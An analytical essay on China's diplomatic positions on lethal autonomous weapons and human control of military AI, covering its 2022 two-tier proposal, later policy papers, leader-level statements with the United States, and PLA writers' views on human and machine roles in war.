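
### The case for banning development too

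Human Rights Watch (2016) called for a ban on development, production and use before fully autonomous weapons enter military arsenals. One reason is that armies tend to use the weapons they have. It had already quoted the report of a 1989 Red Cross meeting on lasers, which predicted that once weapons exist and are cheap and widely available, they will probably be used in "undesirable and illegal ways". An army that owns ten thousand prohibited drones and has trained its soldiers to launch them can break a ban on use within an hour of deciding to. If development is also banned, an army would first have to spend years developing the drones in secret, in violation of the treaty.

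A ban on developing a weapon delays any country that later decides to use it, but the delay may be much shorter when the banned feature is software. A drone that needs human approval for each strike can already find and select its targets, so removing the approval step may take only a software update. Banning the development of fully autonomous weapons would therefore gain little time unless the ban also covered many supervised weapons, which neither China nor the other major military powers would accept.

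States also have to plan for what their rivals could do, whatever those rivals have promised. Suppose two countries sign a treaty that bans only the use of autonomous weapons, and each watches the other legally test swarms. Neither can inspect the other's software. A cautious general in either country would prepare for a breach by building more swarms, which the other side would notice. Human Rights Watch expected this sort of arms race because most states would want to keep pace with their enemies.

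China's own 2016 paper supports the same conclusion. Although China asked for a protocol on use, the paper warned that "the development and use of LAWS" would lower the threshold and cost of war and make wars more frequent. If possessing these weapons makes governments readier to fight, a rule that applies only once the fighting has started would do little to prevent those wars.

### The swarm contest

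The Chinese air force's contest for fully autonomous drone swarms, announced on the same day as the Geneva statement, was also meant to explore new ideas for swarm combat. Kania concluded from the two announcements that China's apparent commitment was unlikely to stop it from building autonomous weapons.

That conclusion is sound, but the coincidence of dates adds little to it. Nothing in Kania's account indicates that the diplomats and the air force coordinated their announcements. The two announcements would have been compatible even if both had concerned the same weapon, because a contest is research and development, which China's proposal left legal.

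Kania's comparison with China's record elsewhere is more informative. She cited the political scientist Iain Johnston, who found that China after Mao had sometimes accepted arms control treaties that constrained it. In cyberspace, however, China denounced American "hegemonism" while building its own offensive capabilities. Kania asked whether China would likewise use the Geneva talks to condemn the United States without restraining itself. A treaty that banned only use would make that easier, because China could support it while openly continuing its weapons programmes.

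### Whether the limit survived

China did not repeat the phrase "use only" in later statements, but it did not clearly abandon it either. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN head calls for a ban* describes a debate in which China wanted states to negotiate new international rules to regulate the "military application" of the technology. "Application" is close in meaning to "use", although regulation is weaker than a ban.

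China came closest to changing its position in its 2022 working paper, which suggested that states work towards "a legal instrument to prohibit such weapons systems", meaning those with all five characteristics. A ban on the weapons themselves could cover developing and possessing them, but in the same sentence China recommended following the example of the laser protocol, which allows both. China may have meant the protocol as a model for which acts to make illegal, in which case it had only added transfer to its 2018 proposal. Or it may have meant only that states can ban a weapon in advance, which would reopen the question of development.

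The paper also calls on countries to "enhance self-restraint on research and development activities", but it does not list activities to avoid or provide for anyone to check compliance. The sentence containing this request follows two paragraphs on weapons that China considers acceptable, for which countries should choose their own measures, and it also asks for human–machine interaction throughout the life cycle of "such weapons systems". On the most natural reading, therefore, China was asking states to be careful in developing permitted weapons.

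In a paper for the CCW parties, China (2025) similarly wrote that both the "development and application" of military AI should contribute to peace and comply with international law. Setting a standard for how states develop weapons assumes that they will continue to develop them.

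## China's division into unacceptable and acceptable systems

China's 2018 texts described only the weapons it wanted to ban. In its 2022 working paper for the expert group, China also described the autonomous weapons that armies could keep. It proposed dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which would be banned, and "acceptable" ones, which would be regulated.

Unacceptable weapons have the five characteristics from 2018: they are lethal, work without any human intervention, cannot be stopped, kill indiscriminately and teach themselves new functions. An acceptable weapon may have "a high degree of autonomy" but is "always under human control". China explains that phrase with three conditions:

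- People can use the weapon in a "secure, credible, reliable and manageable manner".
- People can suspend it at any time.
- It complies with humanitarian law, including distinction, proportionality and precautions.

China wants "tiered and categorized regulation" of acceptable weapons, but it doesn't propose common rules. Each country would choose its own measures and how to carry them out. Countries would share experience through case studies and workshops, train the people who develop and use the weapons, and perhaps write ethical norms together.

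A weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics, and acceptable only if it meets all three conditions. No weapon can be both, because people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time, and one of the five characteristics is that nobody can stop the weapon. But many weapons are neither, because a weapon that lacks one of the five characteristics can still fail any of the three conditions. China has no name or rule for these weapons.

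### "Include but not limited to"

As in 2018, the size of the unacceptable class is not quite clear. In paragraph 11, China writes that the characteristics "should include but not limited to" the five. In paragraph 12, it proposes a legal instrument against weapons "with all of the five characteristics". Suppose a drone flies over a town and attacks anything that moves. Nobody can recall it, and its software never changes, so it has every characteristic except evolution. Whether the ban covers this drone depends on how the two paragraphs are read together.

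- If a weapon must have exactly the listed five, the ban does not cover the drone.
- If "not limited to" lets states add further requirements, the drone is still outside the ban, and even a weapon with all five might escape. States could add, for instance, that the weapon must be designed to attack people.
- If the five are examples of what makes a weapon unacceptable, the ban could cover the drone.

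If the five characteristics are treated as examples, one alone still can't be enough to make a system unacceptable. Otherwise, lethality would make every autonomous weapon with a warhead unacceptable, and the acceptable class would be almost empty. States would therefore have to agree on which combinations make a system unacceptable.

China rejected this reading in July 2022, when the expert group discussed the paper. Canada had objected that the emphasis on lethality could allow non-lethal weapons. According to Acheson (2022), in *Potential convergence confronts persistent obstinance at the GGE on autonomous weapons*, China replied that states must take the five features together. This is a campaigner's summary, not a verbatim record, but it agrees with paragraph 12, so the drone over the town is outside the ban.

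Given China's reply, the phrase "not limited to" can only serve to allow further requirements. The phrase may just be clumsy English, since the version China first circulated, in July 2022, is marked "Unofficial Translation". But China had used almost the same words in 2018, and they remain in the official version, dated two weeks after Canada's question. In 2024, China replied to the United Nations Secretary-General simply that it had proposed "five characteristics" and was willing to keep exploring the issue, according to the Secretary-General's report that year. China's November 2025 paper for the CCW parties mentions neither the characteristics nor the two classes.

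### A munition that has lost its link

The gap between the classes matters for ordinary weapons. Suppose an army sends a loitering munition to spend forty minutes searching a stretch of road for artillery. An operator watches the camera feed and can call the munition off. After ten minutes the enemy jams the radio, and the munition continues alone. Twenty minutes later it finds a gun and dives at it.

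The munition falls into neither category. It seeks artillery and does not learn, and either fact is enough to keep it outside the ban on unacceptable systems. It also does not qualify as acceptable, because nobody could suspend it after the tenth minute.

Many governments are worried about weapons much like this one. When the expert group opened its last session on 31 August 2026, Pakistan described the "paradigm case" as a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long period, and that selects its own engagements. The statement is in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

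China's proposed instrument covers only weapons with all five characteristics, so China can't be proposing that states ban every weapon that fails the test for acceptable weapons.

One could also count every weapon outside the ban as acceptable. This fits China's statement that there are two categories, and armies would probably find it the most convenient reading. But the ability to be suspended at any time would then only describe what acceptable weapons are usually like, and would no longer be a condition they have to meet.

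A more demanding reading is that the munition is acceptable at launch and the army must keep it that way. The army could refuse to launch where it expects jamming, or build in a failsafe so that a munition that loses its link stops searching and disarms itself. The machine would then be suspending itself, but on a person's earlier instructions. The words "always" and "at any time" would be hard to read in their normal sense without some such requirement. The requirement would be a serious military disadvantage, though, because an enemy could defeat every such munition with a jammer.

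China's account of autonomy suggests that it would not want a munition to abort its attack when its communications link fails. China writes that the main purpose of autonomy is "to reduce the dependence on human and external resources" and to help weapons adapt and survive on the battlefield. A munition that aborts when it loses its link lacks much of that benefit. China also wants countries to consider "the confrontation on the modern battlefields" when they regulate acceptable weapons, and an army could cite this as a reason to let the munition continue.

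In practice, China's text lets each country decide whether its own weapons are unacceptable or acceptable. One country could refuse to use a munition that another buys in large numbers, and both could claim to be following China's proposal. Humanitarian law would still apply to both countries, but the two classes would add no restrictions beyond it.

### What "suspended at any time" would demand

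To suspend a weapon, an operator needs a working link, enough time and some understanding of what the weapon is about to do.

The link must work in both directions throughout the task, since the operator must see what is happening as well as send commands. Hills and distance can interrupt it even without enemy interference. Turkey told the expert group in August 2026 that some systems must retain limited autonomy to complete their missions or defend themselves when communications are degraded. China used softer language before 2022. In a 2021 position paper, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote only that "efforts must be made" to ensure that humans could suspend weapons.

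The time available to abort an attack depends on the weapon's speed. A munition that dives from a kilometre away at 50 metres per second takes 20 seconds to hit. If the picture takes one second to reach the operator, the operator takes ten seconds to notice a mistake and the abort command takes another second, the munition has eight seconds left to turn away. A missile flying at 500 metres per second covers the same kilometre in two seconds, which is too short for the operator to intervene. Many ordinary fire-and-forget missiles would therefore fail China's condition. China asks the expert group to distinguish automatic weapons from autonomous ones, which might exempt these missiles, but it does not say where the boundary is.

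An operator who supervises many weapons has even less time for each one. In March 2026 the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation demonstrated a swarm in which one operator directed up to 96 drones, according to Mako's *Compliance by Design III* (Lieber Institute, 2026). If all 96 chose targets within the same minute, the operator would have about 0.6 seconds for each. A button that halts the whole swarm would satisfy China's wording, but an operator might hesitate to stop 95 correct attacks because one looks doubtful.

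To know when to press the button, the operator also needs a display showing what the weapon is about to attack, what else is nearby and, preferably, why the weapon selected that target. What the operator knew at launch also becomes less useful. Ireland warned that an operator's assessment of a target degrades the longer a system operates in space and time, according to the United Nations transcript of the same day's afternoon meeting.

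An off switch does little about this problem, which is one reason to limit how long and how far a weapon may search. The Secretary-General's 2024 report lists six elements of human control that states had put forward:

- sufficient information about the weapon and its surroundings
- the ability to exercise the judgment that humanitarian law requires
- limits on tasks and targets
- limits on duration, area and scale
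- the ability to change the mission
- the ability to interrupt or deactivate the system

China's 2022 paper spells out only the last of these.

Under China's conditions, even an operator with a perfect communications link, plenty of time and a clear picture of the situation could only veto an attack. The conditions therefore put a human on the loop rather than in it. Mako likewise finds China's position closer to supervision than to human approval of every attack.

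### The European proposal of 2022

Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden (2022) submitted their own two-tier proposal to the same session.

| | China | Seven European states |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons to ban | Those with all five characteristics | Fully autonomous lethal weapons "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command" |
| Weapons to regulate | Those "always under human control" | All other lethal weapons with autonomy |
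| Ability to stop the weapon | At any time | When necessary, "unless technically not feasible" |
| Limits on area and time | None specified | Required, but varying with the situation |
| Suspected violations | No procedure | Reporting, investigation and, where appropriate, prosecution |

The European ban is also narrow, because few weapons would be completely outside a chain of command. An officer who orders a launch normally does so within one. According to SWP, a German research institute, France and Germany hold that a fully autonomous weapon can modify its strategic mission as well as select and attack targets. The munition over the road can't modify its mission, so it wouldn't count as fully autonomous.

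The two proposals differ more in how they treat the remaining weapons. The Europeans would regulate every lethal autonomous weapon they would not ban, so the munition with the broken link falls under their rules. If deactivating it was not technically feasible, they would let it continue, provided that people had set limits on its targets, area and time and understood it well enough to predict its behaviour. Canada took a similar view in the July 2022 discussion, arguing that keeping human control over a weapon's whole life cycle does not always require controlling it in real time.

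China's condition is therefore stricter as written, since it makes no exception for feasibility. But the European rules would probably restrain an army more, because a commander can follow a time limit even when the radio fails. The Europeans left much of the implementation to individual states and did not specify that their commitments would be legally binding.

### China's reasons and Mako's criticism

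China defends its narrow ban by dividing the "killing chain" into links such as observation, orientation, decision and action. It argues that autonomy at some of these links need not make a weapon indiscriminate. For example, a highly autonomous reconnaissance drone raises no humanitarian concern if its autonomy plays no part in the killing. On this basis, China warns that general prohibitions could weaken legitimate defence, a warning it repeated in its 2024 reply to the Secretary-General.

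This is a good argument against banning all military autonomy, but the main proposals in Geneva would not do that. Most focus on weapons that select and strike targets, which already excludes the reconnaissance drone. China's paper does not explain why a weapon that decides and acts alone, and kills indiscriminately, should be banned only if it also learns.

China's concern about defence is widely shared. The African parties to the CCW said in August 2026 that new measures should not constrain the lawful development of technology that states need for their security. They also thought that the expert group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations, so a state can share the concern without supporting a ban as narrow as China's.

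In its paper, China asks the expert group to distinguish offensive weapons from defensive ones, and weapons used against equipment from those used against people. These distinctions are the start of a better classification, because a system that shoots down missiles over a warship endangers few civilians, while one that hunts people in a city endangers many. But China does not use either distinction to define its two classes.

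Mako calls China's stance comfortable and nearly free of risk, because requiring all five characteristics leaves out many capabilities that China is developing. This is right about the ban, but Mako also writes that weapons outside the ban may be autonomous as long as there is "appropriate" human involvement. The 2022 paper does not use that word. Its standard, "always under human control", is stricter and, if applied literally, would require China to restrict some weapons that its proposed ban does not cover.

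Mako's other objection is that it is harder to establish who is accountable when a weapon has substantial autonomy and people have only a loosely defined role. The European proposal has the same difficulty, although it at least provides for investigations. Under China's proposal, the state that owns the weapon would choose the measures and judge whether they were adequate.

In *Compliance by Design III*, Mako finds little public evidence that Chinese manufacturers included abort functions in the initial design of the armed drones they export. This is weak evidence that the drones lack them, since a secretive industry would publish equally little if every drone had one. Mako adds that these drones are mainly remotely piloted. The lack of public evidence is a more serious problem for China's test, because outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese weapon "can be suspended by human beings at any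 time", and China's proposal would not require China to show them.

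## Human control in China's wider military AI policy

China's 2022 working paper on autonomous weapons at least contains a test, since people must be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Most Chinese statements about human control appear elsewhere: in papers on military AI in general, in papers on AI of every kind, and in accounts of President Xi Jinping's meetings with American presidents. Nearly all of them contain the phrase "under human control" or something close to it. The phrase can stand for any of three claims:

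- Humans can intervene, by stopping or redirecting the machine while it is working.
- Humans bear responsibility for what the machine does.
- The machine stays controllable, in the sense that it does what the state that owns it wants and nothing else.

These do not always occur together. Suppose the loitering munition that has lost its radio link attacks a gun just as a school bus pulls up alongside. Nobody could intervene, but the officer who ordered the launch may still have to answer for the deaths, and the army would consider the munition controllable because it operated as ordered. Conversely, if mutinous soldiers have a drone with a reliable abort button, they can stop it at any moment, but the state has lost control of it.

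### The policy papers of 2021 to 2025

China submitted a paper on military AI to the CCW's review conference on 13 December 2021. According to the state news agency Xinhua (2021), China's disarmament ambassador, Li Song, described it as China's first proposal to regulate the military uses of AI and the first of its kind under the convention. The paper, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021), says weapons "must be under human control" and states must make efforts "to ensure human suspension at any time". It calls humans the "final subject of responsibility" and says states therefore need accountability mechanisms and trained operators. It also says states should keep improving the "security, reliability and manageability" of the technology.

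Much of the paper is about relations between states. China asked major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage" through AI and said that nobody should use it to start a war or pursue hegemony. A state could follow this advice and still use fully autonomous weapons, provided it used them only in self-defence.

The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed the paper as "gibberish". The headline is accurate, because the closest China came to limiting the building of such weapons was to ask for self-restraint in research. But the sentence about suspension is not gibberish, because it is specific enough for an engineer to test a weapon against it.

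Xinhua (2022) reported that China submitted a paper on AI ethics to the annual meeting of CCW parties on 16 November 2022, three months after the final version of the paper on autonomous weapons. The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) says governments should require laboratories and companies to ensure that AI is "always under the control of humans". This covers far more technology than the 2021 clause, but it is less useful for judging a weapon because it does not mention suspension or command. The paper does ask that "relevant personnel" fully understand what an AI system can do, where it fails and what consequences it might have, whereas in 2021 China had asked only for "necessary training". Campaigners consider such understanding part of meaningful human control.

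The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) is a general programme for AI, which China also had circulated as a United Nations General Assembly document. It says developers should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Its only sentence on armed forces asks all countries, "especially major countries", to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI. Read literally, the initiative expects developers, but not armed forces, to keep AI under human control. China probably didn't intend this difference. The initiative is mostly about civilian technology and the right of developing countries to share in it, so the lack of a clause on human control of weapons is weak evidence of a retreat.

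China addressed weapons again in April 2025, when it answered a General Assembly request for views on military AI. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025) says in a single sentence that states should treat humans as the final subject of responsibility and keep weapon systems under human control. It omits the earlier suspension requirement. The ministry listed responsibility and control under a "people-centered approach", a phrase that also covers human dignity and human rights.

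China issued two more documents in November 2025. In its paper for the CCW parties, it repeated the "people centered" principle but did not ask for human control of weapons. The word "control" appears mainly in the phrase "arms control" and in a request that states improve their "control capacities" in managing conventional weapons, which refers to keeping track of their arsenals. In an arms-control white paper, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote that humans must take "ultimate responsibility" and that weapons must be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions".

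| Document | Control clause | Humans can intervene | Humans bear responsibility | Controllability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI paper, December 2021 | Weapons "must be under human control" | Yes, states must make efforts to ensure it | Yes | "Manageability" |
| AI ethics paper, November 2022 | AI "always under the control of humans" | Not mentioned | Only general accountability rules | "Controllable" |
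| Global initiative, October 2023 | AI "always remains under human control" | Not mentioned | Only general accountability rules | "Controllable" |
| UN submission, April 2025 | Weapons "must be under human control" | Not mentioned | Yes | "Controllable" |
| CCW paper, November 2025 | None | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | National "control capacities" |
| White paper, November 2025 | Weapons under control "to prevent unauthorized actions" | Not mentioned | Yes | "Controllable" |

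The arms control department of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs handles both the civilian and military texts, which may explain why they share so much vocabulary. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence Issues* lists the ethics paper and the global initiative alongside the 2025 submission on military AI, as well as a Global AI Governance Action Plan from July 2025 and an initiative on AI cooperation from September 2025.

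### What changed in the wording

The main change is that China stopped mentioning suspension. The 2021 paper made it a goal and the August 2022 paper made it a condition for an acceptable weapon, but none of the three documents from 2025 includes it. China may not have abandoned the idea, since the later documents discuss weapons in only a paragraph or two and all three refer to the 2021 paper with approval. Diplomats could still quote that paper to hold China to suspension. But if China regarded the ability to suspend a weapon as essential, it would probably have mentioned it even in such short passages.

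The white paper's explanation of control is more informative than the omission. In 2021, the words next to "human control" were about stopping a weapon. In 2025, they were about unauthorized actions, so the purpose of control is that a weapon should not do what nobody ordered. That is controllability. It would rule out a drone that starts attacking targets of its own choosing outside its orders, and perhaps also a drone that a junior officer launches without permission. It would not rule out the munition that hits the gun beside the school bus, because its commanders had authorized exactly that kind of attack. (The white paper separately requires compliance with humanitarian law, under which the attack might still be illegal.)

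The white paper also states that "human beings rather than weapons" should decide the outcome of a war. This idea in Chinese communist thought goes back to Mao Zedong's lectures on the war with Japan, and Chinese military writers have their own views of what it means for AI. The statement alone doesn't require a human to approve or supervise any particular strike. An army could believe that its soldiers' courage and generals' judgment win wars and still launch munitions that nobody can recall.

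In all of these papers, China mainly says what "countries" should do. It doesn't describe how its own forces keep weapons under control, who may authorize an autonomous attack, or what happens to an officer who launches one wrongly. Its clearest promise about its own conduct is in the white paper, which says China "does not and will not" take part in an AI arms race. The same sentence says China plans to advance its "military intelligence" (the use of AI in its forces) in line with "global military revolution trends". A rival that is also following those trends would find it hard to tell China's plans from an arms race.

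### The military AI summits

China has also endorsed a non-binding political declaration on military AI, but not three others. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM. At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, China joined the United States and about sixty other governments in a short "call to action". It sent a delegation to the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not endorse the longer "blueprint for action", which about sixty governments supported. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, but China and the United States did not. China has also not joined an American-led declaration on military AI and autonomy, launched in 2023.

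China does not seem to have published a detailed objection to the Seoul or A Coruña text, so its reasons have to be inferred from its general policy. It likely objects in part to the forum, since a few dozen states wrote each text at a summit. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in the white paper that codes of conduct from "certain country blocs" cannot replace universally accepted norms, and that the United Nations should have the central role in governing new technologies. The ministry's April 2025 submission likewise asked for governance frameworks based on broad participation and consensus.

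But the Hague summit was also outside the United Nations, and China signed there, so the forum can't be the whole explanation unless China became stricter about it after 2023. Perhaps China was willing to endorse a general appeal but became more cautious as the texts grew more specific. Its relations with the organizers may also have mattered, since South Korea is an American ally and Spain and the Netherlands belong to NATO. A dispute over human responsibility is the least likely cause, because the A Coruña principles affirmed that humans remain responsible for AI-powered weapons, which China had been saying since 2021. The principles also encouraged states to share information about national oversight where security allowed, and China discloses very little such information.

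After Seoul, a critic could say that Washington had accepted a common standard and Beijing had not. By February 2026 the United States had also declined, which makes China's refusal look less distinctive. The most important understandings between the two governments were by then coming from meetings of their leaders.

### The 2024 statement on nuclear weapons

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start government talks on AI, and officials met once, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The two leaders met again in Lima that November and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that states should develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible" manner. 央视新闻's *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), a programme from China's state broadcaster, recounts these events. The White House published both points at the time. There was no treaty,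 but the two governments' written accounts of the meeting state the commitment in nearly identical terms.

In the second point, the United States accepted China's phrase "prudent and responsible", which China had used in its 2021 paper and again in the 2023 initiative. This was a small concession, as no government claims to develop weapons irresponsibly. The nuclear point was closer to an existing American position. The United States, Britain and France had made a similar commitment in 2022, while China had not made one before Lima. Russia has made no matching pledge.

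The commitment covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon. Before that decision, sensors detect an apparent attack, analysts assess it and advisers present options. AI could do much of this work without breaching the commitment. A leader who has ten minutes to respond, and whose only evidence is a machine's warning of incoming missiles, has only limited control over the decision.

The Chinese programme included a non-nuclear example of the problem, from an American news report of September 2026. An American analyst had used a chatbot that misidentified a merchant ship's cargo, and the resulting intelligence report described the ship as carrying nuclear material. American forces were preparing to board it when an officer rechecked the report and found that AI had helped to produce it. Humans would have made the decision to board, but on the basis of false information. The episode can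 also be read as support for human control, since a human noticed the mistake.

The pledge doesn't cover conventional weapons either, even where they could set off a nuclear war. Neither government would break the pledge if its autonomous drone destroyed a mobile launcher that happened to carry nuclear missiles, but the launcher's owner might take the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces.

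The commitment probably required China to give up little. China has long promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and a state that plans to absorb an attack before responding has little need for a machine that can launch within seconds. But the US Defense Department has reported that China is working towards the ability to launch while enemy missiles are still in the air, which would shorten the time for a human decision and make the commitment harder to keep. Having the commitment in writing before such a change is useful, although neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures to check compliance.

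### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

The next understanding concerned military decisions more broadly, but its content is much less clear. Xi and President Donald Trump agreed in May 2026 to hold government talks on AI. In Washington that September, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Moneycontrol Hindi's *‘AI इंसानों के कंट्रोल में रहे’* (2026) reported that Xi told Trump at the White House that the two leading AI powers had a responsibility to keep the technology under human control.

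Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had travelled there with Trump, described the result on CNBC the next day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him as saying the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". (SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI.) Later in the interview, Bessent put it differently again, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

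These are different rules. A rule that humans must be involved in *any* military decision that AI makes covers every strike by every munition. A rule that AI may not be autonomous in *major* actions probably exempts a single munition searching a road for guns, since destroying one gun is hardly a major action. The version about launching operations is weaker still, because humans always launch major operations. Once a general has ordered an offensive, ten thousand drones could select and attack their own targets without breaking the rule. "Involved" is also undefined, so it could mean a human in the loop or only a signature on that morning's order.

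China's own account of the meeting is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published the same day. Xi said that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions. It also attributes the statement on AI to Xi, whereas it uses the word "agreed" for a plan to draw up an action programme for relations between the two countries.

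In the official English, Xi's words about control are identical to those in the 2023 initiative, where they described a duty of AI developers. They are compatible with Bessent's account, because AI in general includes AI in weapons. But China used its most general phrase about control, when it could have said that weapons must be under human control, as it had in 2021 and twice in 2025, or repeated the Lima wording about nuclear weapons.

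Bessent's remarks before the trip also suggest that weapons were not the main subject. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, in a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". A model escaping its developers' control is a different concern from a drone attacking without approval. The leaders may have discussed both, or Bessent may have given a military meaning to a broader exchange.

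There is a recent precedent for an American account claiming more agreement than the Chinese one. After the September summit, the White House announced that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", as CBS News noted. When a reporter asked about this, China's foreign ministry answered only that it "respects" the American wording and that the parties could continue to "seek consensus", according to 赵's report for the state broadcaster, *外交部发言人就人工智能问题答记者问* (2026). In November, Xinhua's English account of Shenzhen still called the technology "artificial intelligence".

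The only public source for an agreement on military decisions is the American side, chiefly Treasury Secretary Bessent, who was speaking from memory in a television interview. Neither government appears to have published a joint text. More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima statement is narrower, but both governments put it in writing in matching words, and China's state broadcaster was still citing it in October 2026. The leaders' next meeting, at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, would be an obvious occasion to agree matching wording on the Shenzhen understanding. Trump's reluctance to add new guardrails, which ChinaTechNews dates to the September summit, makes a detailed text less likely.

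## What Chinese military writers say about humans and machines in war

China's diplomats usually say only a sentence or two about human control of weapons, but its military officers and defence scholars have published thousands of articles on AI in war, mostly in Chinese and largely for one another.

Chinese military writers call the coming form of war "intelligentized warfare", meaning war in which AI shapes both decisions and weapons. Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, describes intelligentization as the last of three overlapping phases in the modernization of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), after mechanization (machinery) and informatization (networks and data). If a drone films a tank in an informatized army, the network sends the footage to a commander, who decides what to do. In an intelligentized army, software recognizes the tank, ranks it against other targets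 and proposes an attack, perhaps before the commander has seen the footage.

RAND (2026) calls intelligentization a top priority of Xi Jinping. According to *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military* (Varma, 2026), Xi told the Politburo in July 2026 that the PLA should "gradually build an intelligent military system". But Bresnick found that the PLA had released no official guidance on intelligentized warfare and that definitions of it were "purposefully vague". Articles by Chinese military writers are therefore the main public evidence of what humans are supposed to do in such a war.

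Chinese military writers usually argue for giving machines more work because machines are faster. An article in the PLA Daily (2021) estimated that armies took about three days to observe a target, decide and act in the Gulf War of 1991, three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. By 2020, drones over Nagorno-Karabakh could find and strike a target almost at once. The article argued that decisions based only on a commander's experience look slow and dull-witted by comparison.

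The armed drones over Nagorno-Karabakh were fast largely because each carried both the camera and the missile, and many had a remote pilot who chose when to fire. The figures therefore don't show that human involvement was the main limit on speed.

### Who is writing

Orders from the Central Military Commission, the body headed by Xi that commands the armed forces, would settle what the PLA's policy is. Kania knew of no Chinese counterpart to the US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons when she wrote her 2020 Brookings paper, and no such order seems to have become public since. Textbooks such as the National Defence University's *Science of Military Strategy* show what the PLA teaches its senior officers, but they don't have the force of orders.

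The *PLA Daily* is the commission's own newspaper. Lim (2026) points out in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* that the newspaper publishes nothing without institutional authorization. Authorization means that an opinion is acceptable, not that it is policy. Some military newspapers also use such articles for teaching. *Dominating the Battlefield* (Zhao and Su, 2024) was written for a series in the navy's newspaper meant to help sailors understand intelligent warfare.

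In *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page *PLA Daily* article, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng (2025) discuss artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI on a par with humans. Both work at the National Defence University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu has held the rank of major general and was chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, so the article deserves more weight than a columnist's speculation.

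### How the writers divide the work

In a *PLA Daily* article of 24 November 2026, Zhang Guangshan and Meng Guangteng sum up the division of labour as "human brains judge quality, machines handle quantity". Algorithms would analyse radio, network and other data within seconds or milliseconds, estimate what the enemy might do, and list possible plans with their chances of success and drawbacks. Commanders would concentrate on strategy, creative thinking and weighing values. For example, the algorithms might report that forty vehicles are moving north, that they are probably artillery, and that an air strike has a 70 per cent chance of stopping them. The commander would decide whether stopping them is worth the danger to a nearby town.

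But the two writers also want algorithms to remove "noise" from the large volume of battlefield data, so that commanders receive a finished intelligence product. The commander then weighs values using information that software has already filtered. If the software discarded a few refugees' cars as irrelevant, the commander would not take those refugees into account when making judgments about civilians.

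Zhang and Meng also describe soldiers, drones and command posts as "nodes" that should observe and judge for themselves without waiting for instructions. If an enemy destroys a headquarters, the other nodes keep the basic cycle going. This independence concerns understanding the situation. Whether a drone that has lost its headquarters may also open fire is a separate decision that matters much more for human control.

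Other writers divide the work similarly. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, a study from Japan's defence research institute, found that they expected it to become normal for humans and machines to make decisions together. A *PLA Daily* article favoured a model in which "humans plan and AI executes", according to The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). How much this model restricts AI depends on how detailed the plan is. If a commander orders the destruction of all artillery along a road, munitions that find and hit each gun by themselves are still executing a human plan.

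Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University, proposed using algorithms to produce the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time. Zhu made the proposal in the journal *China Military Science*, according to Syzov's August 2026 report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA. In a more cautious article in the same journal, scholars from Zhu's university and the National University of Defence Technology proposed using algorithms to help commanders process information and develop plans.

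### Who decides to fire

Writers in the *PLA Daily* most often argue that the final decision belongs to a human commander. Lim quotes several versions of this argument, including a 2025 article whose writer held that only a human can bear the risk and responsibility of war. *How Command Competence Can Meet the Challenge of Algorithms*, published in the newspaper on 3 December 2026, makes the same point. It credits algorithms with fast calculation and humans with value judgments and "ultimate responsibility".

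This argument does not show that a human must decide on each target, because an officer can also take responsibility for a munition that nobody can recall after launch. That conclusion would require a further premise, such as that nobody can take responsibility for a target they never saw.

Rong and Hu describe a dilemma over whether humans or machines should have the authority to fire. They write that the deterrent effect of AGI weapons will be "greatly diminished" if humans keep that authority, but they also ask, "can human life and death truly be placed in the hands of machines"? They conclude that AI must remain under human control, partly because someone might misuse it in a moment of passion. This is an odd argument for human control, since the danger comes from a human, but it makes more sense if they mean that the institution should control both the machine and the person using it.

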